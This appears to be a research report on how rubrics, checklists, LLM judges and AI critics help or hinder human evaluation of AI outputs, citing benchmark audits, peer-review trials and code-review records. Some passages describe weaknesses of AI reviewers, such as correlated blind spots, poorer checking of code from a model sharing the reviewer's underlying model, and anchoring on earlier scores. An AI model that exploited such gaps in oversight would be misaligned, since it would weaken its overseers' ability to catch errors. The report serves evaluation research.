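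These ratings show that most of the listed items belong, but not that the list is complete, because the annotators rated only items that somebody had already thought of. Judging whether an item belongs is much easier than coming up with a missing one, as Chen and colleagues found with language models.

Yifei and colleagues also made the task easier by using a language model to remove questions to which good answers could vary widely. On the remaining questions, the best system they tested still covered only 75% of the rubric content and fully addressed fewer than 11% of the items that required a particular citation. Some answers may have failed those items because they cited a different paper that supports the same point, much as judges sometimes mark down valid translations for departing from a reference.

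Rubrics for similar questions are another source of items. Dhole and Agichtein found that a language model wrote rubrics much more like the physicians' when it saw such rubrics first. A pharmacist could likewise look up rubrics for other painkillers before writing a new one. This would probably help with considerations that recur, such as effects on the kidneys, but not with one that every earlier author had overlooked.

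### Comparing independent lists

A developer can estimate how much is missing by having two people write lists independently. If the second list contains only half of the items on the first, both people have probably overlooked a lot.

*RubricRAG* includes a measure of this kind. It matches each item on a reference list to the most similar item on a new list, and counts the reference item as missed if their similarity is below a chosen threshold. The share of items missed depends on the threshold, and the measure assumes that the reference list is complete, which is in doubt.

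*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compares 116 human-written checklist items with 158 that GPT-4o generated for the same tasks, matching them by hand. GPT-4o's lists included 67 (58%) of the human items, and the human lists included 104 (66%) of GPT-4o's items. The two counts differ because one broad item can match several narrow ones. Items that only GPT-4o listed often covered considerations that the task didn't state but that mattered for judging the response. Items that only people listed were mostly about format.

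If the model and the humans overlooked considerations independently, these figures imply that the model's lists would contain roughly 58% of all the relevant considerations and the human lists roughly 66%. About 14% (0.42 × 0.34) would appear on neither. The real share missing from both is probably higher, because language models learn from human writing and are likely to overlook some of the same things people do. Some considerations are also hard for anyone to think of, so both lists are likely to miss them.

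Merging independently written lists of criteria can improve scoring. In *Think Together and Work Better*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2024) had four human experts and four language models read the same news summaries and list what to look for when rating them. The experts contributed more useful ideas about coherence and fluency, while the models contributed more useful ideas about whether a summary matched its source and selected the important content. An LLM judge agreed best with human ratings when its checklist combined ideas from both groups.

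But the method limits each quality to at most five main components, to avoid splitting it too finely. This keeps the checklist short at the risk of losing a consideration that only one expert raised. A developer who wants full coverage should be more reluctant to drop such items, because evaluators will probably also forget a consideration that seven out of eight experts forgot.

Physicians' own answers also differ from the rubrics physicians write. Dhole and Agichtein had a small language model grade human-written HealthBench answers with human-written rubrics, and the answers scored only 0.37 on average. The model may have been too strict, and physicians may leave things out on purpose when they answer a patient. Still, one expert's answer seems to be a poor substitute for a rubric, even if the answer is good.

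### What consensus removes

Developers often keep only the items on which judges agree, instead of merging lists. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinResearchBench II*. They collected 104 questions from users of a financial research service and had ten AI products write a report on each. Language models then read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes-or-no items.

Two filters reduced this number. The first kept an item only if three LLM judges agreed on all ten reports, which left 3,687 items. The second removed items that every report met or every report failed, since these can't distinguish between products. That left 2,600 items, 18% of the original list.

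The first filter is so strict that it would discard most items even if all were equally clear. In a test sample, the three judges agreed on 85% of individual judgments. If disagreements were spread evenly and at random, about 20% of items (0.85¹⁰) would get through ten reports without any. The actual figure was 26%. Many discarded items may therefore have been sound items that one judge misjudged once.

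Human judgments support this. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judged the same sample. In the 616 cases where the language models disagreed, the analysts agreed 245 times (40%). Luan and colleagues accept this loss because they would rather have a small set of reliable items than a large, noisy one. They say that calling the surviving items "gold" means they are reproducible and informative, not that each has been proved correct.

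The filter may also favour simple items. When one judge assessed the same reports three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of items about insight, compared with 6.9% of items about following instructions. The filter is therefore more likely to remove an item such as "Does the answer explain why the warning matters?" than one such as "Does the answer have a summary?"

The second filter is more worrying for catching omissions, because it removed 31 items that no report met. If every chatbot left out the kidney warning, this filter would remove the item that checks for it, even though that is the failure developers most need to know about. Keeping such an item would not affect the ranking, because every product would lose the same points.

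There were only 31 of these items, compared with 1,056 that every report met, probably because the language models derived the items from the reports, so a consideration missing from all ten was unlikely to become a candidate. Reading several answers is still a good way to find considerations that only some of them omit, though the rubric's author needs another source to find those that all systems omit. If each of ten answers independently had a 20% chance of mentioning kidneys, at least one would do so 89% of the time, and the rubric's author could then add the item for all of them.

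### Testing a rubric on known failures

The methods for testing evaluators also work for rubrics. A pharmacist can take a good answer, delete the kidney warning and score both versions with the rubric. If the score doesn't change, the rubric lacks an item for that warning. Like other tests that use seeded errors, this one covers only the failures its designer thought of.

Answers that evaluators have judged to be bad can reveal unexpected gaps in a rubric. *Who Validates the Validators?*, discussed below, measures how many of the outputs that a person considers bad fail at least one criterion, and how many of the good ones fail by mistake. Suppose a pharmacist rejects 8 of 20 answers and the rubric catches 5 of them. The other 3 are worth examining because the rubric doesn't cover whatever the pharmacist disliked about them. But if the pharmacist also overlooked the problem with the doses,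 the rubric will appear to agree with the pharmacist.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

Completeness matters more if people who use a list don't notice what it lacks. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice omissions from a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible reasons for a failure into branches. The full tree for a car that won't start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems".

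In one experiment, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch of a tree of possible causes. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three of its main branches. The second group should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". For example, if the first group put 50 cars under the three branches and 8 under "all other problems", the second group should have put 58 under "all other problems".

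Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to causes missing from a fault tree of reasons a car won't start. They attributed too few of the failures to the last branch, "all other problems", and too many to the causes they could see. Even car mechanics made this mistake.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for this underestimate. People may not think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability), may not be sure which branch a cause belongs under (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

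Each explanation would suggest a different remedy for rubrics. If availability is the problem, evaluators need something that brings new considerations to mind, such as inventing several patients who might ask the question. If items are ambiguous, rubric writers should clarify what each one covers. If evaluators trust the list too much, telling them it is incomplete could help, though warnings did little to reduce over-reliance in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment.

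The mechanics estimated frequencies and didn't judge anyone's work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how an evaluator would use a rubric. But an evaluator who ticks off five items about a painkiller could easily get the same feeling that the list covers everything.

In the experiment, people also considered the same causes more important when the researchers split one branch into two. Splitting a rubric item automatically increases its total weight if every item counts equally. A rubric with one item about kidneys and three about taking the painkiller with food gives the food three times the weight, whether or not its writer intended that. Rubric writers therefore need to set the points after they have finished dividing the items.

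### Criteria that change during grading

The pharmacists' procedure assumes they can mostly decide what matters before they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that this is hard. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, then picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. Nine people who worked with language models in industry tried it on a task adapted from a real application.

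Shankar and colleagues describe "criteria drift", in which participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their idea of what the criteria should be. Even participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers concluded that people have to judge outputs before anyone can fully determine the criteria.

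This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task, but it is plausible because some criteria depend on mistakes that only a particular model makes. For example, a pharmacist is unlikely to think of the item "doesn't discourage the patient from asking a doctor" before reading an answer that tells the patient not to ask one.

Criteria that change during grading don't necessarily improve, though. Graders may discover a consideration they had overlooked, or they may get used to a common fault and stop objecting to it. The study didn't test which happened. Graders probably also notice faults in the text more readily than omissions. It is therefore still worth writing a first list of criteria before seeing any answers, then revising it on a trial batch.

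Each revision makes the old scores out of date. Suppose the pharmacists realise after 30 answers that duration matters and add an item worth 5 points. The best version of the medicine answer in the earlier table drops from 15/20 (75%) to 15/25 (60%), even though its text hasn't changed. If they don't regrade the first 30 answers, those answers will seem better than later ones. A trial batch reduces regrading, because the pharmacists can settle most of the changes on 20 answers and then regrade only those.

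### An open item

A rubric can end with an open item for any important error or omission that the other items don't cover. An evaluator who notices the problem with long-term doses can then record it there. Without such an item, the evaluator may leave the problem out or lower the score for an unrelated item, which would mislead anyone who reads the results.

The branch for "all other problems" was also an open item, and people underused it, so just adding the question may achieve little. Asking for something specific would probably work better, such as one person who could be harmed by following the answer, or one fact the evaluator would have added. Evaluators would then have to search for a consideration before reporting that they found none. This could also produce far-fetched complaints, so "none" has to remain an acceptable answer.

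Another difficulty is that nobody can assign points to an unknown flaw in advance. One solution is to treat each entry as a proposed new item. A second expert decides whether the item is valid and how many points it deserves, and the developer applies valid items to every answer to that question. The teaching assistants who logged valid alternative solutions to a chemistry exam used a similar process. Entries from many questions can also reveal gaps in a general rubric. If evaluators write about duration under twenty different medicines, it should become a standard item.

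### What happens when language models use checklists

Most experiments with rubrics and checklists for AI answers use language models as judges. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced ratings on a scale with lists of yes-or-no questions. People chose the aspects to cover and wrote the first questions, then GPT-4o added more and removed unsuitable ones. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

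Lee and colleagues had twelve language models judge news summaries and chat replies with checklists. They report that agreement between the models was 0.45 higher on average than with an established method that uses rating scales. With all twelve models treated as one group, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) rose from 0.09 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 for chat replies. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 for chat replies. For most models, the checklist scores also correlated better with human ratings.

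The large gain in agreement shows that yes-or-no questions make scores less dependent on which model does the judging. But the judges could agree just as well on a list of questions that leaves out something important.

Other results are more mixed. Furuhashi and colleagues tested eight language models with six methods of generating checklists. Each model first judged an answer several times without a checklist, and received one only if its verdicts varied. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and method when the task was to choose the better of two answers, but in none when the task was to score a single answer. No method was best for every model.

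The researchers also removed items one at a time to see how each one affected the match between the judge's scores and human scores. In checklists that had made the match worse, about 40% of the items seemed to contribute to the problem. But the researchers read a sample of these items and considered more than 85% usable, and many overlapped with items that people had written.

One explanation is that the human scores were flawed. The experts who scored single answers agreed only weakly with each other, with correlations of 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones. If those experts overlooked the kidney warning, an item about kidneys would make a judge agree with them less. A developer who keeps only the items that predict human scores could therefore remove the items that cover what people miss.

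In *RESEARCHQA*, rubrics only slightly improved an LLM judge's agreement with experts. The judge agreed with experts 71% of the time when it chose between two answers directly, and 74% of the time when it also considered how well each answer covered the rubric. Experts agreed with each other 84% of the time.

### Rubrics in human hands

These results don't carry over directly to an expensive evaluation by a person. A person may start to skim when answering 101 questions about a report, while a language model can answer them all without getting tired. But an item about kidneys might help a person more than a model, if the person knows the medicine but wasn't thinking of it and the model would have considered kidneys anyway. Measuring the effect requires a trial in which some experts judge answers with a rubric and others judge the same answers without one.

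The closest evidence in this report comes from programmers. A request to think about security helped them far more than the checklist items did, although the flaws were well known. In a trial of rubrics, researchers should therefore give the second group a short instruction to look for omissions, to separate the effect of the rubric's items from the effect of attention. Researchers should also plant some omissions that the rubric doesn't mention. If the fault-tree result applies to evaluators, people with a rubric would find more of the listed omissions but fewer of the others.

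Smaller human tests show that people can still disagree when they apply checklist items. Lee and colleagues had three people apply their checklist for relevance to 100 summaries, and their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.53). They report agreement of about 0.7 among the people who originally rated these summaries on a scale. The two groups of raters judged different qualities, so this doesn't show that the checklist made agreement worse, but there is no sign of the gain seen with language models.

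The three financial analysts in *FinResearchBench II* also had yes-or-no items and long experience, but they all agreed in only 77% of cases. The wording of the items is one likely cause. Dhole and colleagues give "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that is easy to read but hard to apply, and they cite a 1997 article by Popham on how vague criteria can lead raters to rely on their overall impression. Two pharmacists who disagree about whether an answer "adequately warns about kidney disease" would seldom disagree about whether it "tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking the painkiller".

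## Evidence from review systems in everyday use

Records of everyday use can show whether busy reviewers act on an aid and keep doing so. These reviewers have other work waiting and may see the same aid hundreds of times. Their verdicts determine whether a journal publishes a paper or a company ships a program. Most people in the experiments so far judged only a few outputs for a researcher, and little depended on their decisions.

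Records from everyday review systems rarely show how many flaws people missed, because nobody planted the flaws or listed them in advance. The records often lack a comparison group too. Researchers can count what people did, such as how many comments they acted on, but these counts don't measure the share of flaws that people found.

### Feedback for conference reviewers

One exception to the lack of comparison groups is a large randomized trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference that received more than 11,000 papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for AI feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

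A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could post comments on a review an hour after the reviewer submitted it. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs saw them. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It posted comments on 18,946 reviews, usually three or four on each. Most of the other selected reviews seemed good enough to need no comments, and the rest received none because the system's comments failed automatic quality checks.

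The researchers chose not to have the system suggest new criticisms. If a reviewer of the medicine answer wrote "The safety advice is incomplete", such a system would prompt the reviewer to say which advice was missing, but it wouldn't mention kidneys. Looking for an example might still lead the reviewer to think of kidneys. The trial therefore shows whether busy reviewers respond to feedback, but not whether they notice more flaws.

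Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out the 3,521 selected reviews that received no comments. If the reviewers who wrote those revised them at the control group's rate, about 24% of the whole feedback group revised their reviews, and the effect was about 14 percentage points instead of 17.

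Reviewers who made revisions added 80 words on average. A language model estimated that they adopted 12,222 of the system's comments, or about 18% of the total. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, so this result doesn't describe the typical review in the feedback group. Across that whole group, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

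More specific comments aren't always more important. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question is clearer, but the reviewer may simply have replaced a question the paper answered with one it didn't.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the three groups of papers were about equal in size, the plausible effects range from almost none to a rise of about 3 points. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, consider the result consistent with the system's purpose of improving the discussion between authors and reviewers. Authors did write 6% longer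 replies to reviews in the feedback group.

Acceptance rates are also a crude measure of review quality. If better reviews led the conference to reject ten weak papers and accept ten strong ones in their place, the rate would stay the same.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) reports that AI-assisted reviews at the previous year's conference raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. Those reviewers had chosen to use AI, and may have used it to write their reviews rather than to improve ones they had already written, so the two results don't contradict each other.

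### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* comes closer to showing what reviewers miss. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' real peer reviews. The researchers generated the AI criticisms for the study rather than collecting them from everyday use. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro the manuscripts from before peer review, along with any supplementary files and code, and asked each model for up to five criticisms per paper.

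The scientists, who worked in the papers' fields, judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they judged whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported | Number meeting all three standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
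| Top-rated human | 92% | 48% | 544 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% | 236 |

(The percentages are averages across papers. The last column counts a criticism twice if two scientists assessed it.)

The AI reviewers were wrong or unclear in 14% to 18% of their criticisms, about twice as often as the best human reviewer. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms that met all three standards. But the best human reviewers made about twice as many such criticisms, because human reviews had no limit on criticisms and averaged about nine. An author who wants to know everything that is wrong with a paper would care more about the number of criticisms that meet the standards than the percentage.

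The limit of five criticisms may have made the AI reviewers' percentages look better, since a reviewer limited to five will probably choose its strongest, although the researchers describe the limit as a stricter bar. The limit also seems to have reduced coverage. The researchers later built an automatic benchmark from 78 of the papers. When they raised the limit from 5 to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4, the share of good human criticisms that it matched rose from 27% to 42%. According to an AI judge, the quality of its criticisms did not fall.

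### What only people or only AI noticed

The researchers had a language model compare criticisms in pairs to find out which were unique. Two criticisms counted as a match if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The model's judgments matched human labels on 93% of a test sample, and the researchers corrected their estimates for its errors.

The AI reviewers found real problems that nobody on the human panel had raised. About 26% of the AI criticisms (uncertainty range 16% to 35%) matched nothing in any human review. The scientists considered 82% of these unmatched criticisms correct, and 48% met all three standards.

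Some of these problems probably took tedious work to find. In their comments, the scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods, and next most often for reading the submitted code. In a paper on using neural networks in quantum physics, GPT-5.2 found that the main text and the algorithm described the central formula differently. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who assessed the criticism admitted to rarely reading code in a review because it takes so long.

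People also raised many problems that the AI reviewers didn't. The three AI reviewers together matched only 46% of the human criticisms, and 59% of those that met all three standards. For 83% of human criticisms, at least one AI reviewer had criticised the same part of the paper, but often for a different reason.

The AI reviewers also tended to miss the same criticisms. On average, one AI reviewer matched about 27% of human criticisms, and the three together matched 46%. If their misses had been independent, they would have matched 61% together (1 − 0.73³). A developer who adds a second and third critic model may therefore gain less than expected, even if each model is good.

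Only 26% of a human reviewer's criticisms matched one in another human's review of the same paper. If reviewers noticed problems independently, each would have raised only about a quarter of the possible criticisms. But not every criticism identifies a real flaw, and editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise, so 26% isn't the rate at which reviewers detect flaws. The data also omit any problem that every reviewer missed.

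### Reports of things that aren't missing

Of the 260 comments that described a weakness of the AI reviewers, 37 were about reviewers criticising a paper for omitting something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that the paper had a procedure for this, with its own equation. The researchers think such mistakes happen because an AI reviewer that runs out of space for a long document summarises earlier material and loses details.

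The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not including everything needed to repeat the analysis. The scientist agreed that the information was missing, but explained that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep it within the collaboration.

An evaluator would catch one of these mistakes more easily than the other. If a critic wrongly reports that the medicine answer has no kidney warning, the evaluator can find the warning in the last paragraph within seconds. If the critic demands a warning about a side effect that pharmacists rarely mention in a short answer, the evaluator has to know the field to reject the demand.

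Even experts often disagree about how much a criticism matters. When two scientists both judged the same criticism correct, they rated its significance the same only about 60% of the time.

### Comments that lead to code changes

Companies that use AI code reviewers can measure how often programmers respond to them. Trębacz and colleagues describe an automated reviewer that checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside users. When it leaves a comment, programmers at OpenAI change the code in 52.7% of cases.

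This rate doesn't count bugs the reviewer didn't comment on. Suppose 100 proposed changes contain 40 serious bugs. The reviewer leaves 50 comments, and programmers act on 26 of them, or 52%. If 20 of those 26 fix serious bugs, the reviewer has helped remove half of the serious bugs. If only 4 do, and the other 22 tidy up the code, it has helped remove a tenth. The company would report 52% in both cases. A reviewer could even score 100% by commenting only on the one bug it was most confident about.

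The rate doesn't measure correctness either. A programmer might accept a doubtful comment because changing the code is quicker than arguing, especially since programmers often use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to make the change. Another might agree with a comment but leave the problem for later.

The reviewer also comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes entirely by itself. Those comments lead to a code change 46% of the time, versus 53% for comments on human-written changes. The other 64% get no comment. They may be sound or contain bugs the reviewer missed.

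OpenAI tested how many known bugs the reviewer finds. The bugs came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the test left out any bug the earlier reviewer had missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't show whether new findings are correct. The reviewer did better on human-written code than on code written by Codex, which has the same underlying model as the reviewer.

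They also report that fewer accepted changes now need a bug fix later. This measure is closer to what a company cares about, but they give no figures, and the programmers or their coding tools may have improved over the same period. They warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. That would worsen the narrowing of attention in Tufano's experiment, because programmers might stop looking altogether.

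### Who reviews code written by AI

When AI systems write more code, people have more to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Projects accepted changes by AI agents several times faster than changes by people and discussed them less. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the programmer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

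Projects seem to have become more careful. In mid-2025, they accepted more than half of the agents' changes without human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as an independent review. When a programmer checks code that they asked an agent to write, a researcher can count this as an independent review or as the programmer checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones. They also cite research by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented less. So more changes could be getting a review while each review becomes less thorough. None of these records show how many bugs the reviewers found.

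Most of the paper analyses what programmers say about the subject. The researchers sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, had a language model label the claims in them, and worked out by hand how the claims fit together. Some programmers think review has become the bottleneck, because agents write code faster than people can read it. Some worry that they will stop understanding their own programs. Others think AI can take over reviewing too.

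These are opinions, even if many people share them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their sources over-represent early adopters and vendors, and that AI may have written some of the texts. The opinions are still useful for deciding what to measure, such as whether reviewers with more code to read find a smaller share of its bugs.

### A coding benchmark that passed its check

Unlike peer review and company records, benchmarks sometimes provide a second, more careful look at outputs that evaluators have already approved. SWE-bench is a collection of real faults reported in open-source Python programs, which an AI system has to fix without seeing the tests used to check its solutions. A correct fix can fail a test that is too strict, much as an evaluator might reject a good answer because it differs from the reference.

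OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually careful attempt to remove such problems. Ninety-three Python developers used a written rubric to screen 1,699 coding problems. They judged whether each description gave enough information and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, rating the severity of each issue from 0 to 3. They could also report any other major fault in their own words. Before starting, they had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled.

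Three developers judged each problem separately, and OpenAI rejected the problem if any of them reported a severe fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, or about 1,160. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained for the new benchmark.

A year and a half later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

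In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 problems, the tests checked for behaviour that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that programmers had fixed at the same time. The last seven problems had various other faults.

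The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall share would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. The true share could be higher. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible, and that some of the original fixes were in models' training data. A model that has memorized the fix can pass an unfair test, so some faulty problems may be among those that o3 solved. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those more easily.

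The original screening may still have caught most of the faulty problems. If all 1,160 rejected problems were faulty, along with about 16% of the 540 that passed, the developers caught about 93% of the faulty ones. If only half of the rejections were justified, they caught about 87%. Even at these detection rates, at least one in six of the problems that passed was faulty, because so many of the original problems were.

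The rubric covered these faults, since one of its two main questions was whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The developers probably missed them because that question is hard to answer. To notice that a test is too strict, a developer has to think of a correct solution that differs from the original, which is much like thinking of something missing from an answer. The developers also weren't necessarily experts in the programs. The auditors had more reviewers per problem, and the model's repeated failures gave them reason to suspect these particular problems.

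OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but it has similar faults. In a later audit, OpenAI had an automated system and human annotators check it separately. The system flagged 200 tasks (27.4%) and the annotators flagged 249 (34.1%). The totals are similar, but they don't show whether the system and the annotators found the same faults. This audit also looked for tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

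### Errors in expert-written mathematics problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and planned to have people check them thoroughly before publishing new scores.

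Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of an original 350, leaving 338. The update therefore addressed errors in 147 problems, or 42% of the collection. The share was 43% for the main set and 38% for the 50 hardest problems.

Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, the 42% covers the whole benchmark, so selection doesn't inflate it. A correction can change a question's wording or its answer, and the changelog doesn't separate the two, so the figure doesn't show how many stored answers were wrong. The count also leaves out any errors the review missed.

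Calling the problems "vetted" doesn't show how the original reviewers checked them. The most reliable check would be to solve each problem independently, but a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but a reviewer can follow every step and still miss a case the solution omits. A program later compares AI systems' answers with the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the program marks a correct answer as a failure, and people may never check why the two differ.

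The FrontierMath review is a promising real example of AI helping to find flaws in work that experts had approved, as CriticGPT did with training answers rated flawless. It isn't clear how much the AI contributed, because the changelog doesn't separate errors that the AI flagged from those that people found while checking, and a second human review without AI might have found many of them too. To measure the AI's contribution, Epoch AI could give one group of mathematicians the AI's flags and ask another to check the same problems without them.

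## How to combine the aids: order, number of reviewers and cost

A developer with a rubric, a handbook and a critic model has to decide when to show each one to the evaluator, how many people should judge the same answer, and how much time to give each person. Few experiments have compared complete procedures, so the developer has to settle some of this by calculation.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

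Evaluators who start from an AI review may search less on their own, as the developers in Tufano's study seem to have done. One remedy is to have evaluators judge first and show them the AI review afterwards.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this remedy and two others. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people had no AI help, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

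| Help | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think | 57% | 27% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those without help when the AI was wrong, and overall results didn't improve. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with the three designs. So people using these designs rejected more bad advice but also some good advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think, but not specifically making them decide first.

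People also found the designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they best resisted its mistakes. A fully correct answer needed both ingredients to be right. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. The rise from 3% to 6% among everyone else was not statistically significant.

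Later tests with professionals give only modest support for deciding first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Accuracy was about the same (91% and 90%), and both groups took a little over three minutes per image, so the extra step added no measurable time.

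But the radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgments, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably ignored a lot of good advice. A pharmacist who treats critiques this way will leave the medicine answer's score unchanged even after reading that the answer lacks a kidney warning.

Physicians in a later trial were more willing than the radiologists to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult an AI system either before or after they worked through written cases. Those who worked alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who started with the AI scored 85%, which was not significantly higher overall, but they scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps,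 the parts that affect treatment. The physicians may have revised more because the AI compared its reasoning with theirs and commented on the differences, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores.

### Why a standard needs independent judgments

These results hardly justify making evaluators go first for the sake of accuracy alone. But an expensive evaluation is also used to test a cheap proxy, and it can't do that if the proxy has influenced it.

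Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this influence can be. They had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people per quotation, and took the majority's labels as correct. The same GPT-4 labels had an F₁ of 0.47 when judged against the labels of people who worked alone, and 0.79 when judged against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's as suggestions.

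The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. A majority of unaided annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while a majority of assisted annotators applied it to 19. The suggestions didn't save time either. The task was subjective, so some of the changed labels may have been improvements, and trained experts might defer less to suggestions. Still, a developer who saw only the assisted result would conclude that GPT-4 could replace the annotators.

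Some annotation projects already take this precaution. In one, described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a language model's output only after making their own first judgments. The output then helped them find some examples they had overlooked.

The AI reviewer needs the same protection. In the trial with physicians, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, which were in the same message. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. Its agreement therefore gave the physician little extra evidence.

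Scores have a similar effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes adding a note that the text was a revision with a low earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note, by up to 0.7 points on average. In a test with one model and one task, a warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect, so leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is safer.

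### How many reviewers

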